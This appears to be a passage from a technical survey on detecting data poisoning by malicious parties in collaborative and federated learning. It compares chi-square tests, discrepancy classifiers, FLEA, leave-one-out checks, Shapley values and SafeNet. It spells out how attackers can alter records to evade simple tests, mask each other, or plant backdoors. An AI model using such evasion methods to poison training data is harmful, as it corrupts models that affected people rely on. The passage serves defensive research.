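$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(k-1)}}$$

$N$ is the total number of records in the table, and $k$ is its number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. $V$ ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0.008 for the two honest banks at either size, so a threshold on $V$ would not flag them just for having many records.

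The usual thresholds for $V$ are too high for this purpose. *DXSP*, a study of gestures in persuasion, follows the convention that 0.10 is a small effect, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large. Altering 100 of a bank's 2,000 applications gives a $V$ of only 0.07, even though the p-value is 0.00001. A threshold of 0.10 would let through party rates of up to about 7.5% however many records the parties had, so the advantage of a large dataset would be lost.

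The coordinating party would do better to base its threshold on how much honest parties vary. If the share of women at honest banks typically varies by two percentage points around its average, two honest banks will typically differ by 2.8 points. An attack then has to shift the share by about eight points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. That shift corresponds to a party rate of almost 9%, and collecting more records does not reduce it.

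If a bank's differences from the others are stable, the coordinating party can compare the bank with its own earlier contributions, so that it isn't flagged for its usual mix of customers. This comparison cannot detect a bank that has altered its records from the start, and it may flag an honest bank that has opened branches in a new region.

The test can also raise false alarms because it assumes that records are independent. A customer who applies for three mortgages contributes three applications with the same sex and probably similar incomes, so 2,000 applications may contain much less information than the formula assumes. *DXSP* had this problem with 138 observations in groups of three. It shuffled the outcomes between whole groups 10,000 times, recomputed the statistic each time and counted how often it was at least as large as the observed value. The coordinating party could similarly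 shuffle customers between two banks, keeping each customer's applications together.

### Rare values and text

The chi-square p-value is an approximation that becomes inaccurate when expected counts are small. *Machine learning-driven identification of virulence determinants in Borrelia burgdorferi*, a study of the bacterium that causes Lyme disease, uses the common rule that results may be biased if any expected count is below 1 or if more than 20% of cells have expected counts below 5. The study merged rare categories to avoid this.

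Merging rare categories can hide poisoning if the malicious party deliberately chose one of them. Suppose 0.2% of applicants come from a certain country, about four at each bank, and the malicious bank creates a link between that country and rejection. Changing 20 records to list that country multiplies the bank's count for it by six. If the coordinating party has merged the country into an "other" group with 200 applicants per bank, the same change adds at most a tenth to the group and looks like chance.

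Hayes and Ohrimenko considered the test inapplicable to text because text features are sparse, with most words occurring in very few documents. Sparsity is a good reason to avoid the chi-square approximation, but an exact test can calculate the probability directly. Suppose a word occurs in two of the 1,075 texts held by each NEWS20 party, and one party inserts it into 31 more. The word then occurs in 33 of that party's texts and two of an honest party's. If each of these 35 texts were equally likely to belong to either party, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 4 in 100 million.

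Testing 20,000 words across 45 pairs of parties would require 900,000 tests. The result would still be significant at the corrected threshold of about 6 in 100 million. On randomly divided texts, an exact test could therefore detect a rare word inserted into about 3% of a party's texts, so sparsity alone does not rule out the approach. An attacker could use a common word instead, but would have to insert it more often to create a false link.

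Differences between honest parties are a bigger obstacle for text. One hospital's notes contain its name, its doctors' names and phrases from its forms, none of which appear in another hospital's notes. Thousands of words would differ significantly in frequency between any two hospitals, and one inserted word would be hard to pick out among them.

The coordinating party has to divide numerical attributes such as income into ranges before it can count records, and it will miss a change that stays within one range.

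### Testing the attribute together with the label

A test on one attribute can miss the false link because the link is between the attribute and the label. The attack that Hayes and Ohrimenko describe also changes the attribute's overall share, but a more careful attacker could avoid this.

Suppose every bank rejects 20% of men and 20% of women. The malicious bank records 60 of its rejected men as women and 60 of its accepted women as men. It has altered 120 records, a party rate of 6%.

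| | Women rejected | Women accepted | Men rejected | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bank | 40 | 160 | 360 | 1,440 |
| Malicious bank | 100 | 100 | 300 | 1,500 |

Both banks still have 200 women and 400 rejections, so separate tests on sex and on the decision each give a statistic of zero. But half of the women at the malicious bank are now rejected, and the rejection rate among women across all ten banks has risen from 20% to 23%.

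A chi-square test on the four combinations of sex and decision easily detects the attack, with a statistic of 46 on three degrees of freedom and a p-value below one in a billion. To keep the frequencies of these combinations unchanged as well, the attacker would have to preserve the original link between sex and rejection, which would defeat the purpose of the attack.

Testing the full table of combinations helps only a little against the ordinary attack. With 20 altered records, the p-value falls only from 0.35 to 0.29, because the extra degrees of freedom offset most of the gain. Comparing only the banks' rejected applications works much better, because this group contains all the altered records and leaves out the other 1,600 applications, which add noise. The malicious bank has 58 women among its 400 rejections and the honest bank has 40, which gives a p-value of about 0.05.

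Testing rejected applications separately lowers the party rate that a single test detects 80% of the time from 3.1% to about 1.5%. The coordinating party doesn't know which label is contaminated, so it has to test accepted applications too, which doubles the number of tests to 1,170. After correction for that many tests, the detectable rate is about 2.9%, compared with 5.5% for the tests that ignore the label. The improvement is greatest when the contaminated label is rare. Separating the applications would help very little if the attack targeted accepted ones, which make up 80% of the total.

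The coordinating party can also allow for honest differences between the banks' customers by comparing only how strongly sex and rejection are linked within each bank. One measure of this is the odds ratio, which here is the number of women rejected times the number of men accepted, divided by the number of women accepted times the number of men rejected. It equals 1 at the honest bank. After the ordinary attack on 100 records, it is 4.3 at the malicious bank, and the difference between the banks is more than six standard errors. An honest bank with twice as many female applicants as the others would still have an odds ratio near 1, but the test on sex alone would flag it.

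Many data analysts already calculate a related figure when they choose attributes for a model. *Review of feature selection approaches based on grouping of features* describes the chi-square test of an attribute against the label, in which a higher value indicates stronger dependence. The coordinating party could run this test on each party's data separately and look for an unusual result. With 20 altered records, the malicious bank's own table gives a p-value of about 0.01. The p-value is this low only because sex and rejection are unrelated in the invented data. If they are linked at every bank, all the p-values may be small, and the coordinating party has to compare the strength of the links instead.

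Adding the label means more tests, each on fewer records. With 20 topics instead of two decisions, a NEWS20 party has only about 54 texts per label, too few for a chi-square test on most words. Treating every combination as a separate value also requires more data. *Two Party Distribution Testing* (Andoni, Malkin and Shekel Nosatzki, 2018) analyzes how many records two parties need to tell whether their distributions differ, and shows how they can do this without revealing their records to each other. For small differences, the number of records grows with the square root of the number of possible values and with the inverse square of the difference. A table with 100 combinations therefore needs about three times as many records as one with ten to detect a difference of the same total size.

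Looking for false links that involve two attributes at once requires many more tests. Thirteen attributes form 78 pairs, so testing them across 45 pairs of parties takes 3,510 tests, even without the label. At some point, comparing whole records with a classifier becomes more practical than testing every combination.

These tests still assume that the attribute and the label have the same relationship at every honest party. This is weaker than assuming that the parties have identical customers, but it can fail. A bank that really does reject women more often than other banks do, because of its lending rules or its staff's prejudice, would produce the same table as a bank that had falsified its records. The test would correctly flag the relationship as unusual, but the coordinating party would need evidence from outside the data, such as the original applications, to find out whether it is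 genuine.

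## Comparing whole datasets with a classifier

To use chi-square tests, the coordinating party has to choose which attributes and combinations of attributes to count. When there are too many to test, it can instead train a classifier to find a difference between two parties' records.

The standard measure for this is the discrepancy. Take a family of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear ones, which add up weighted attributes and compare the total with a threshold. Let $\text{err}_S(h)$ be the share of records in dataset $S$ that classifier $h$ labels wrongly. The discrepancy between two datasets is the largest difference in error that any classifier in the family shows between them:

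$$\text{disc}(S_1, S_2) = \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \text{err}_{S_1}(h) - \text{err}_{S_2}(h) \right|$$

If attributes and labels are related in the same way in both parties' datasets, every classifier performs about equally well on both. A high discrepancy means at least one classifier fits one party's records much better than the other's.

### A changed link between normal-looking columns

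The careful attacker described earlier swapped the recorded sex of 60 rejected men and 60 accepted women, which left its bank's totals unchanged. If sex is the only attribute, there are four possible classifiers:

| Classifier | Error at the honest bank | Error at the malicious bank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Reject everyone | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Reject women, accept men | 26% | 20% | 6 points |
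| Accept women, reject men | 74% | 80% | 6 points |

The discrepancy is 0.06, the same as the party rate. The classifier that rejects women and accepts men misclassified all 120 altered records before they were altered, and now classifies them all correctly.

With more attributes there are far too many classifiers to list, but for two labels the coordinating party can find a good one by ordinary training. It flips every label in one dataset, merges the two datasets and trains a classifier on the result. Flipping turns wrong answers into right ones, so a classifier with few errors on the merged data is one that does well on one original dataset and badly on the other. If the family contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, then

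$$\text{disc}(S_1, S_2) = 1 - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left( \text{err}_{\bar{S}_1}(h) + \text{err}_{S_2}(h) \right)$$

where $\bar{S}_1$ is $S_1$ with flipped labels. In the example, the best classifier accepts women and rejects men. Its error is 20% on the malicious bank's flipped records and 74% on the honest bank's, and 1 − 0.94 gives 0.06 again. With two identical datasets the errors would always add up to 100%.

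Training only approximates the minimum, because finding it exactly is intractable even for linear classifiers. The trick also requires exactly two labels, so with four risk grades, the coordinating party could test each grade against the other three combined.

### Weighting sources by a trusted set

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, used discrepancy to decide how much each source should count in training. Their method needs a small reference set of trusted records. It estimates the discrepancy $d_i$ between each source and the reference set, then chooses non-negative weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1 and minimise

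$$\sum_i \alpha_i d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of records from source $i$. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set. The second is a regularisation term, which is smallest when the weights are proportional to the sources' sizes, so it discourages the method from discarding useful data over small differences. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the closest source, and a very large $\lambda$ amounts to pooling everything. Konstantinov and Lampert set $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that gives the fewest errors on held-out parts of the reference set.

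Suppose ten banks have 2,000 records each. Nine have the same discrepancy from the reference set, and the malicious bank's is 0.06 higher. The malicious bank's weight falls from 10% to about 5% with $\lambda = 16$, and to zero with $\lambda = 8$. A low weight is therefore a warning sign. However, a false link barely changes overall accuracy, so cross-validation may select a $\lambda$ too large to exclude the bank.

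The method can also work on private data. If the reference set can be shared, each party computes its own discrepancy and sends only that number, ideally from inside a trusted execution environment so that the party cannot falsify it. Otherwise, the server can search for the best classifier by asking each party for gradients, which indicate how to adjust the classifier. The server needs to see each party's gradients separately, so this does not work if secure aggregation reveals only their sum.

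In one of Konstantinov and Lampert's experiments, nobody had altered any data. The sources were Amazon reviews of 957 products, with 100 reviews each, and the task was to tell positive from negative reviews of one product. The average error across products was 28.9% with weighted sources, 30.1% with the 100 reference reviews alone and 31.2% with everything pooled. Weighting helped because reviews of some products are of little use for classifying reviews of others. The same calculation could give a low weight to an honest hospital with unusual patients.

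In another experiment, the researchers divided photographs of animals into 60 groups of 500. They trusted one group and corrupted up to 59 others, for example by giving every picture the same label, shuffling the labels or blurring the images. They used 85 yes-or-no questions about the animals and six kinds of corruption, so each setting gave 510 comparisons between the weighted method and pooling. The table shows how many of these the weighted method won by a clear margin.

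| Share of each corrupted source altered | 10 corrupted sources | 30 corrupted sources | 50 corrupted sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 115 | 370 | 468 |
| 50% | 0 | 158 | 241 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The method never did clearly worse than pooling, but at a party rate of 20% it almost never did better. These figures measure accuracy rather than detection. Pooling may have lost too little accuracy at 20% for the method to improve on it, and the discrepancies could still have identified the corrupted sources. Konstantinov and Lampert did not report whether the discrepancies did so.

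### Comparing the parties with each other

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, removed the need for a reference set. Their method computes the discrepancy between every pair of sources and trusts a source if its discrepancy with at least half the others is within a threshold. If fewer than half the sources are bad, every trusted source must be close to at least one honest source.

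The threshold is very loose because it comes from a theoretical guarantee that honest sources will pass. In *FLEA*, Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) found that the method had almost no effect in their experiments. The formula they used gives a threshold of about 0.63 for ten banks with 2,000 applications each and a linear classifier on 13 attributes. The careful attacker's discrepancy is only 0.06, and each bank would need nearly 400,000 applications to lower the threshold that far.

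Their own method, FLEA, ranks the parties instead. It is designed to train models that treat protected groups alike even if some sources are bad. It suits this problem well because a contamination attack often links a protected attribute, such as sex or race, to a label.

The coordinating party first names the protected attribute, which has two values in the basic version. FLEA then compares every pair of parties on the discrepancy and two further measures. For a classifier $h$, let $\Gamma_S(h)$ be the share of one group in dataset $S$ that receives the positive decision minus the share of the other group that does. The disparity is the largest difference in this gap that any classifier shows between the two datasets:

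$$\text{disp}(S_1, S_2) = \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Gamma_{S_1}(h) - \Gamma_{S_2}(h) \right|$$

FLEA estimates it by training a classifier to predict each person's group in one dataset and the opposite group in the other, with equal weight on both groups. The remaining measure, which Iofinova and colleagues call disbalance, is the difference between the two datasets in the protected group's share of the records.

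The disparity doesn't depend on the recorded labels, but it can still reveal the attack because falsified records keep their other attributes. Suppose 60% of rejected applicants and 20% of accepted ones have low incomes. At an honest bank that rejects 20% of each sex, 28% of each sex have low incomes. If the malicious bank alters 100 rejected applications so that they all list the applicant as a woman, 38% of the women and 26% of the men in its data have low incomes.

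| Measure | What it compares here | Honest bank | Malicious bank | Difference | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | Error of "reject women, accept men" | 26% | 21.5% | 4.5 points | 3.3 |
| Disparity | Share of women with low incomes minus share of men | 0 | 11.6 points | 11.6 points | 2.6 |
| Disbalance | Women's share of applicants | 10% | 14.5% | 4.5 points | 4.4 |

The disparity gives the largest difference because it compares women with men instead of averaging over all applicants. It is also the noisiest because it depends on only a few hundred women. Training adds more noise to both the discrepancy and the disparity because it selects the classifier with the largest difference, even when that difference is partly due to chance.

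FLEA adds the three measures to get one score for each pair of parties. With ten parties and the recommended setting, it then finds each party's fifth-lowest score with the other parties. It keeps the six parties for which this score is lowest and trains the model on their data.

At least six of the ten parties must be honest. Each honest party then has at least five honest neighbours, so the distance to its fifth-closest neighbour is low. A malicious party has at most three allies, so its fifth-closest neighbour is at least as far away as the nearest honest party. If its alterations are large enough to do harm, that distance is high.

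This setting always discards four of the ten parties, even if only one is malicious, so an excluded party is not necessarily suspect. If the coordinating party expects at most one attacker, it can change the setting to keep nine. The distances are more useful for detection because they show whether one party is far from the others or the last few in the ranking are nearly tied.

### FLEA's guarantee and results

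Iofinova and colleagues proved that if more than half of the sources are honest and each source has enough records, then the data FLEA keeps give nearly correct estimates of every classifier's error and unfairness. This holds whatever the bad sources contain. The error in these estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records per source. The guarantee concerns the model's quality, so FLEA may keep a malicious party's data if the alterations barely affect these estimates.

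The proof allows each honest party's data to differ only slightly from the population that the model will serve. It measures this difference by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of records. The distance must be less than one eighteenth of the smaller group's share. If women make up 10% of applicants, the limit is under 0.6 percentage points, so the guarantee doesn't cover a bank where women make up 11%.

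In practice FLEA tolerated larger differences. The FLEA paper divided ADULT, with income as the label this time, among five parties, two of them bad. It also used US census data divided by state into 51 sources, where even honest sources have different data. It tested ten manipulations, such as overwriting every label with the person's sex, as well as unaltered data. The table gives the worst accuracy and the worst fairness across all of these tests, in percent. Fairness is 100% minus the gap in positive decisions between men and women.

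| Method | ADULT, 2 of 5 bad | Census, 20 of 51 bad | Census, 25 of 51 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling all the data | 66.2 / 77.6 | 71.2 / 73.4 | 58.2 / 73.9 |
| Konstantinov and colleagues | 69.3 / 77.6 | 71.2 / 73.4 | 58.2 / 73.9 |
| FLEA | 70.2 / 97.9 | 75.3 / 99.4 | 74.0 / 94.2 |
| Honest sources only | 70.3 / 98.2 | 75.3 / 99.7 | 75.1 / 99.6 |

FLEA nearly matched training on only the honest sources, except when almost half of the sources were bad. With only five bad sources, it kept just 26 of the 51 and so dropped at least 20 honest ones, but this did not reduce accuracy. The discrepancy contributed most, and without it the worst accuracy on ADULT fell from 70.3% to 63.7%.

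Iofinova and colleagues applied every manipulation to a bad source's whole dataset, so their results do not show how FLEA would perform if only a few percent of a party's data were poisoned. They also gave no detection rate, because they could not tell which manipulated sources would have harmed the model.

The coordinating party also has to name the right attribute. Sex and race are obvious candidates in mortgage lending, but nobody would think to name "BMW" when classifying newsgroup postings. If the attacker chose an attribute the coordinating party did not name, FLEA would have to rely mostly on the discrepancy.

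### A trusted set or an honest majority

A trusted reference set works even if most of the parties are malicious. With 50 of the 59 animal sources fully corrupted, Konstantinov and Lampert's method still beat pooling in most comparisons. However, the reference set has to represent everyone the model will serve. If its records come from one region, honest banks elsewhere will have a high discrepancy. A small set also gives imprecise estimates. In the mortgage example, the estimated error rate of the classifier that rejects women has a standard error of about two percentage points on 500 reference records and more than four on 100.

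Comparing the parties with each other requires no extra data, but an attacker that controls six of ten parties can make the four honest ones look like outliers. The method can also fail without an attacker. If six banks serve cities and four serve rural areas, FLEA may discard the rural banks' data.

In *Defense via Consensus* (2026), a learner adapts a base model using data from several sources, knowing who supplied each example but not whom to trust. The defence only requires the wanted behaviour to appear in more sources than any single unwanted behaviour, which is a weaker condition than an honest majority. Four honest banks could therefore outweigh six malicious ones that each taught a different false link, but not six that all taught the same one. The method aims to suppress unwanted behaviour in the model and does not try to identify the party that caused it.

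### Small party rates

Altering one of a party's $n$ records changes any classifier's error on that party's data by at most $1/n$, so an attack can raise the discrepancy by at most the party rate. An attack on 20 of 2,000 applications can raise it by at most one percentage point, however much it harms a small group. Iofinova and colleagues added the disparity partly because altering a few records in a rare group can change that group's data a lot and still leave the discrepancy nearly unchanged. But if an honest bank has only four applicants from a certain country, it has too few records to estimate the disparity for that country.

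A richer family of classifiers can detect more complicated links, but it also picks up more differences that are due to chance. If the family can give a separate answer for each of $k$ equally common combinations of attributes, two honest banks with $n$ records each will show an average discrepancy of about $0.56\sqrt{k/n}$. With 2,000 records each, this is 4 points for ten combinations and 13 points for 100. An attack with a true discrepancy of 6 points, spread evenly over the 100 combinations, would raise the measured value only from about 12.6 to 13.5 points, an increase typical of the variation between honest pairs.

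The coordinating party can remove the upward bias by training the classifier on half of each party's records and measuring the difference in error on the other half, but this leaves fewer records for each step. It can also use linear classifiers to choose the sources and then train a more flexible model on the kept data, a compromise that Iofinova and colleagues tested. On ADULT, with decision trees as the final model, the worst accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 78.5% for honest sources alone. FLEA's guarantee does not cover this combination, and linear classifiers could miss a false link that only the trees can learn.

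*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) analyses a method that selects individual training examples by how well a model fitted to them predicts trusted target data. It proves that, given enough clean examples, the method rejects every corrupted example as the size of the corruption grows without limit. This result applies to blatant errors, but the records altered in a contamination attack look ordinary, so it gives little assurance that the method would reject them.

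### Honest differences

The discrepancy also cannot separate contamination from honest heterogeneity. *Data Distribution Valuation* (2024), which compares data vendors without a reference set, describes each vendor's data as a mixture

$$P_i = (1 - \varepsilon_i)P^* + \varepsilon_i Q_i$$

in which $P^*$ is the common distribution, $Q_i$ is whatever is particular to the vendor and $\varepsilon_i$ is its share. The formula is meant to describe honest differences, but it fits a contaminating party equally well, with the altered records as $Q_i$ and the party rate as $\varepsilon_i$. A bank with 5% unusual customers and a bank with 5% falsified records can have the same discrepancy from everyone else.

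A coordinating party that finds a high discrepancy can examine the classifier that produced it. If the classifier is linear, its weights show which attributes matter most, and the coordinating party can then test those attributes together with the label. A different customer base could easily explain a difference that depends on income and region. If the difference depends almost entirely on sex, the bank's original applications are worth checking.

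## Training without one party and testing on its data

The last of the three checks that Hayes and Ohrimenko tried tests only for labels that are inconsistent with the other parties' data, whereas a classifier that compares two datasets can find any kind of difference between them. For each party, the coordinating party trains a model on all the other parties' records and measures its accuracy on the training records of the party left out. Unusually low accuracy is a warning sign about that party.

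### How far accuracy falls

Let $A$ be the model's accuracy on clean records, $B$ its accuracy on altered ones and $r$ the party rate. Accuracy on the contaminating party's data is then $(1-r)A + rB$, which is lower than $A$ by

$$r(A - B)$$

If $A = 0.72$ and $B = 0.25$, a party rate of 5% lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, and a rate of 1% lowers it by 0.5 points. This value of $A$ is close to the 71.5% that Hayes and Ohrimenko measured for a joint model on ADULT when each party held the records of different occupations, and $B$ is the expected accuracy of random guessing among the four education classes.

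With 2,000 records, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1 point. The smaller drop is too small to distinguish from noise. The larger one is just over two standard errors, but at least one of nine honest parties would show an equally large drop by chance about one time in twelve. Ten times as many records would reduce the standard error to 0.3 points, but the drop at a party rate of 1% would still be only 1.5 standard errors.

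### Altered records with true labels

Even these estimates are too optimistic. They depend on the model usually getting altered records wrong, but the first records the attack alters keep their true labels.

Suppose a model trained on nine honest banks recognises 60% of rejected applications and 90% of accepted ones, and ignores the applicant's sex. Its accuracy at an honest bank, where 20% of applications are rejections, is 84%. The malicious bank changes the recorded sex of 100 rejected applicants to female. The model recognises the same 60 or so of these rejections as it did before the change, so its accuracy at the malicious bank is also 84%.

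The bank has 400 rejected applications, so it can reach a party rate of 20% without falsifying any decisions. Beyond that, accuracy falls quickly, because the model classified 90% of the accepted applications correctly, and its predictions match only 10% of the labels once the bank relabels those applications as rejections.

| Altered records | Party rate | Records with a false label | Accuracy on the bank's data |
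|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 84% |
| 100 | 5% | 0 | 84% |
| 400 | 20% | 0 | 84% |
| 500 | 25% | 100 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 600 | 60% |

The standard error is 0.8 points, so the check would easily detect the two largest attacks but could not detect the others. If women are rejected slightly more often at the honest banks, the smaller attacks could even raise accuracy, because the altered applications would look more like typical rejections.

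Hayes and Ohrimenko found a negligible difference between accuracy on the attacker's data and on a victim's when the altered records were "1-8% of the size of the training set", but they gave no accuracy figures. The "training set" here could be the joint one or the party's own. They described this as a problem with small attacks, but the mortgage example suggests that a fairly large attack can also go undetected if the party has enough records with the contaminated label.

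The coordinating party can recover some of the signal by measuring accuracy separately for women. After the attack alters 100 records, the malicious bank's data contains 290 women, of whom 130 are rejected. The model's accuracy on them is 77%, compared with 84% for women at an honest bank, a gap of about 3.5 standard errors. Accuracy is lower because rejections are harder to predict and this group now contains more of them, though the model is no worse at recognising either approvals or rejections. With only 20 altered records, the gap is 2 points, less than one standard error. A chi-square test of sex and decision jointly can check for the same change without training any models.

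### Testing on common validation records

In a related check, the coordinating party trains one model with a party's data and one without it, then tests both on the same validation records. A party is suspect if including its data makes the model worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this check for individual emails in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) and called it "reject on negative impact".

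To test an email, the researchers drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random, trained the filter with and without the email, and counted how many more validation messages the filter got wrong when the email was included. They averaged the result over five draws. One attack used spam stuffed with dictionary words, so that the filter would learn to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Each attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A simple threshold therefore caught every attack email without false alarms.

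The method failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker used words expected in one future message, such as a competitor's bid. No validation message was similar enough to the target to reveal the damage.

A contamination attack is somewhat easier to detect than that, because the contaminated attribute occurs in the validation records. But the affected group may be small, and the contaminating party's other records improve the model. In the earlier example with four risk grades, the false link reduced overall accuracy by at most 1.3 points. If the bank's honest records raise accuracy by more than that, its net effect is positive and it passes the check.

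*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) adapted the method to federated learning. In each round, the server combines the participants' models with and without each one and compares the results on a small validation set. Error-based rejection ranks participants by how much they increase the error rate. Loss-based rejection uses the increase in loss, which also depends on how confident the model is in each answer. The server then removes the $c$ highest-ranked participants, where $c$ is the largest number of attackers expected.

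In the experiment, 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, jointly trained a simple model to recognise handwritten digits. The server had 100 validation images. It combined the participants' models in one of three ways designed to resist attackers: averaging each parameter after discarding extreme values (trimmed mean), taking the middle value of each parameter (median), or keeping only the model closest to its neighbours (Krum). The table gives the final model's error rate. The attack in the first two rows was designed against the trimmed mean, and the one in the last row against Krum.

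| Combination method | No attack | Attack | Attack, error-based rejection | Attack, loss-based rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |

The small validation set probably explains why error-based rejection did poorly. With 100 images, the error rate can only change in steps of one percentage point, and one participant in 100 will rarely shift it that far, but the loss changes at least slightly with every participant. Error-based rejection made the median worse than no defence, because a server that removes the wrong participants loses honest data. Both rules also remove $c$ participants even when nobody is cheating.

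These attackers tried to increase errors on every kind of image, and a check of overall performance should detect that kind of attack most easily. For attacks with a narrower target, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* mentions a variant by Suciu and colleagues that measures a training example's impact on the targeted classification alone.

The coordinating party doesn't know the target, but it can compute precision for every label and attribute group with each party left out in turn. In the risk-grade example, precision on the worst grade among women was 0.47 with all ten banks. Leaving out the malicious bank should return it to about 0.70, whereas leaving out an honest bank should barely change it. This provides the clean baseline that the precision check lacked and identifies the bank as well as the label and attribute. However, with ten banks the method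 requires ten times as many comparisons, and the validation records have to be trustworthy.

### Attackers that mask each other

All these checks assume that leaving out the attacker produces a clean model. If two banks both relabel accepted men as rejected women, the model trained without one of them still learns the false link from the other. It then predicts some of the excluded bank's false rejections "correctly", so $B$ rises and the drop in accuracy shrinks.

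The false link also causes errors on women at the honest banks, which lowers the model's accuracy on those banks' data and narrows the gap further. This second effect occurs even with a single attacker, because the model tested on each honest bank's data was trained partly on the attacker's data. Hayes and Ohrimenko tried the check with only one attacker, so their result does not show how much masking weakens the check.

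The Shapley value, a measure of contribution from game theory, reduces this problem. It averages a party's effect over every group of other parties that it could join, including groups that contain no other attacker. For $n$ parties in a set $I$, the value of party $i$ is

$$SV_i = \sum_{S \subseteq I \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $v(S)$ is any measure of the model trained on group $S$, usually its accuracy. The weights for each group size add up to the same total.

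The mortgage example shows the difference. Suppose each malicious bank records 300 rejected men as women. Let $v$ be the rejection rate among women in the pooled data, and set $v$ to 20% for an empty group. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Malicious banks out of ten | Rejection rate among women | Fall if one malicious bank is left out | Shapley value of a malicious bank | Shapley value of an honest bank |
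|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | 10.4 | 21.4 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 38.5% | 7.0 | 17.7 | −2.1 |
| 5 | 54.3% | 2.3 | 10.5 | −3.7 |

With five malicious banks instead of one, the effect of leaving one out falls by more than three quarters, while the Shapley value falls by only half. The values for honest banks are negative because their data dilutes the false link. This calculation is easy because it uses a rate that the coordinating party already suspects. If $v$ is instead overall accuracy, a false link that affects few people will barely change the Shapley value.

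The main drawback is the number of models to train. Leaving out each of ten parties in turn takes ten models in addition to the joint one, but exact Shapley values require a model for every possible group, which means 1,023 models for ten parties and more than a million for twenty. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2023) avoids retraining by calculating Shapley values within each round of federated learning. The server averages the models of every possible group of participants, tests each average, and adds up each participant's Shapley values over the rounds.

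Keeping the models and test data private made testing slow. With five participants, ten rounds and a neural network that recognised handwritten digits, the calculation took about 17 minutes without privacy protection, 76 hours with everything encrypted on one server, and 11 hours with a two-server protocol. The two-server time fell to about three hours under the assumption that the average of two models would correctly classify any image that both had classified correctly. For a much simpler model trained on a bank's marketing data, the two-server protocol took just over two minutes. Methods that estimate the Shapley value from a sample of groups helped little, since five participants form only 31 groups.

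This shortcut may bring back some of the masking, because every participant starts a round from the same global model, which has already learned from all the participants' earlier updates. A group without the second attacker still starts from a model that may contain the false link. Zheng and colleagues wanted to reward participants fairly and assumed that everyone would follow the protocol, so they had no reason to consider attackers that mask each other.

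### Honest hospitals that look suspicious

A model may also do badly on an honest party's data. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* describes a model for two hospitals, Massachusetts General and Beth Israel Deaconess. When the researchers trained it at Beth Israel Deaconess and tested it at Massachusetts General, it performed about as well as in their cross-validation. It performed significantly worse when they trained it at Massachusetts General and tested it at Beth Israel Deaconess. A coordinating party that left out each hospital in turn would have suspected Beth Israel Deaconess.

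The researchers still judged that the model transferred well between hospitals. But a difference acceptable for medical use could be larger than the one- or two-point drop that a small attack causes. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the same problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. As the title indicates, performance at other hospitals varied.

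Suppose accuracy at honest banks typically varies by three points around its average. An attack then has to lower accuracy by about eight points for the check to detect it 80% of the time. To cause that drop in the mortgage example, the malicious bank would have to relabel about a tenth of its records after using up all its real rejections, for a party rate of 30%. As with the chi-square test, more records per bank would not help.

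### Training on one party and testing on the rest

The coordinating party can also reverse the check, as suggested earlier for precision, by running each party's local model on everyone else's records.

This version can detect altered records that keep their true labels. After the malicious bank alters 100 applications, 45% of the women in its data are rejected, compared with 16% of the men. A model trained on this data is likely to reject too many women at the other banks. Another attacker cannot mask the effect, because each local model learns from only one party.

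Overall accuracy is still a crude measure of the damage. If the malicious bank's model rejects an extra 30% of women at the honest banks, and a fifth of those extra rejections are correct, its accuracy falls by 18 points among women but by only 1.8 points overall. Honest local models could easily differ by that much, since each is trained on only 2,000 records.

SafeNet, which Chaudhari and colleagues designed for secure multi-party computation, uses local models in this way. Each data owner sets aside some validation records, trains a model on the rest, and sends the model and the validation records to the servers in secret-shared form. The servers pool the validation records, measure every model's accuracy on them, and exclude any model whose accuracy does not exceed a threshold. They never train a joint model. For each new case, the remaining models vote, and the system returns the most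 common answer.

The filter depends on an honest majority. If most owners are honest and all contribute equally many validation records, most of those records are correct, so honest models should score well. Chaudhari and colleagues also proved that the vote is usually right if the number of malicious owners $t$ satisfies

$$t < \frac{m(1 - 2p)}{2(1 - p)}$$

where $m$ is the number of owners and $p$ is the highest error rate of any honest model. With ten banks, this allows four malicious ones if $p$ is 16% and three if it is 28%. The proof assumes that honest models make their errors independently. Banks with similar customers would probably make mistakes on the same difficult applications, so the vote would be less reliable than the formula suggests.

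In one experiment, 20 owners trained models to tell handwritten ones from sevens. A single malicious owner could always insert a backdoor into a model trained on pooled data. With SafeNet, the backdoor never worked, even when nine of the 20 owners were malicious, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 99%. With all ten digits, Chaudhari and colleagues considered a stronger attacker that could choose a different set of nine owners for each image. This attacker succeeded at most half of the time.

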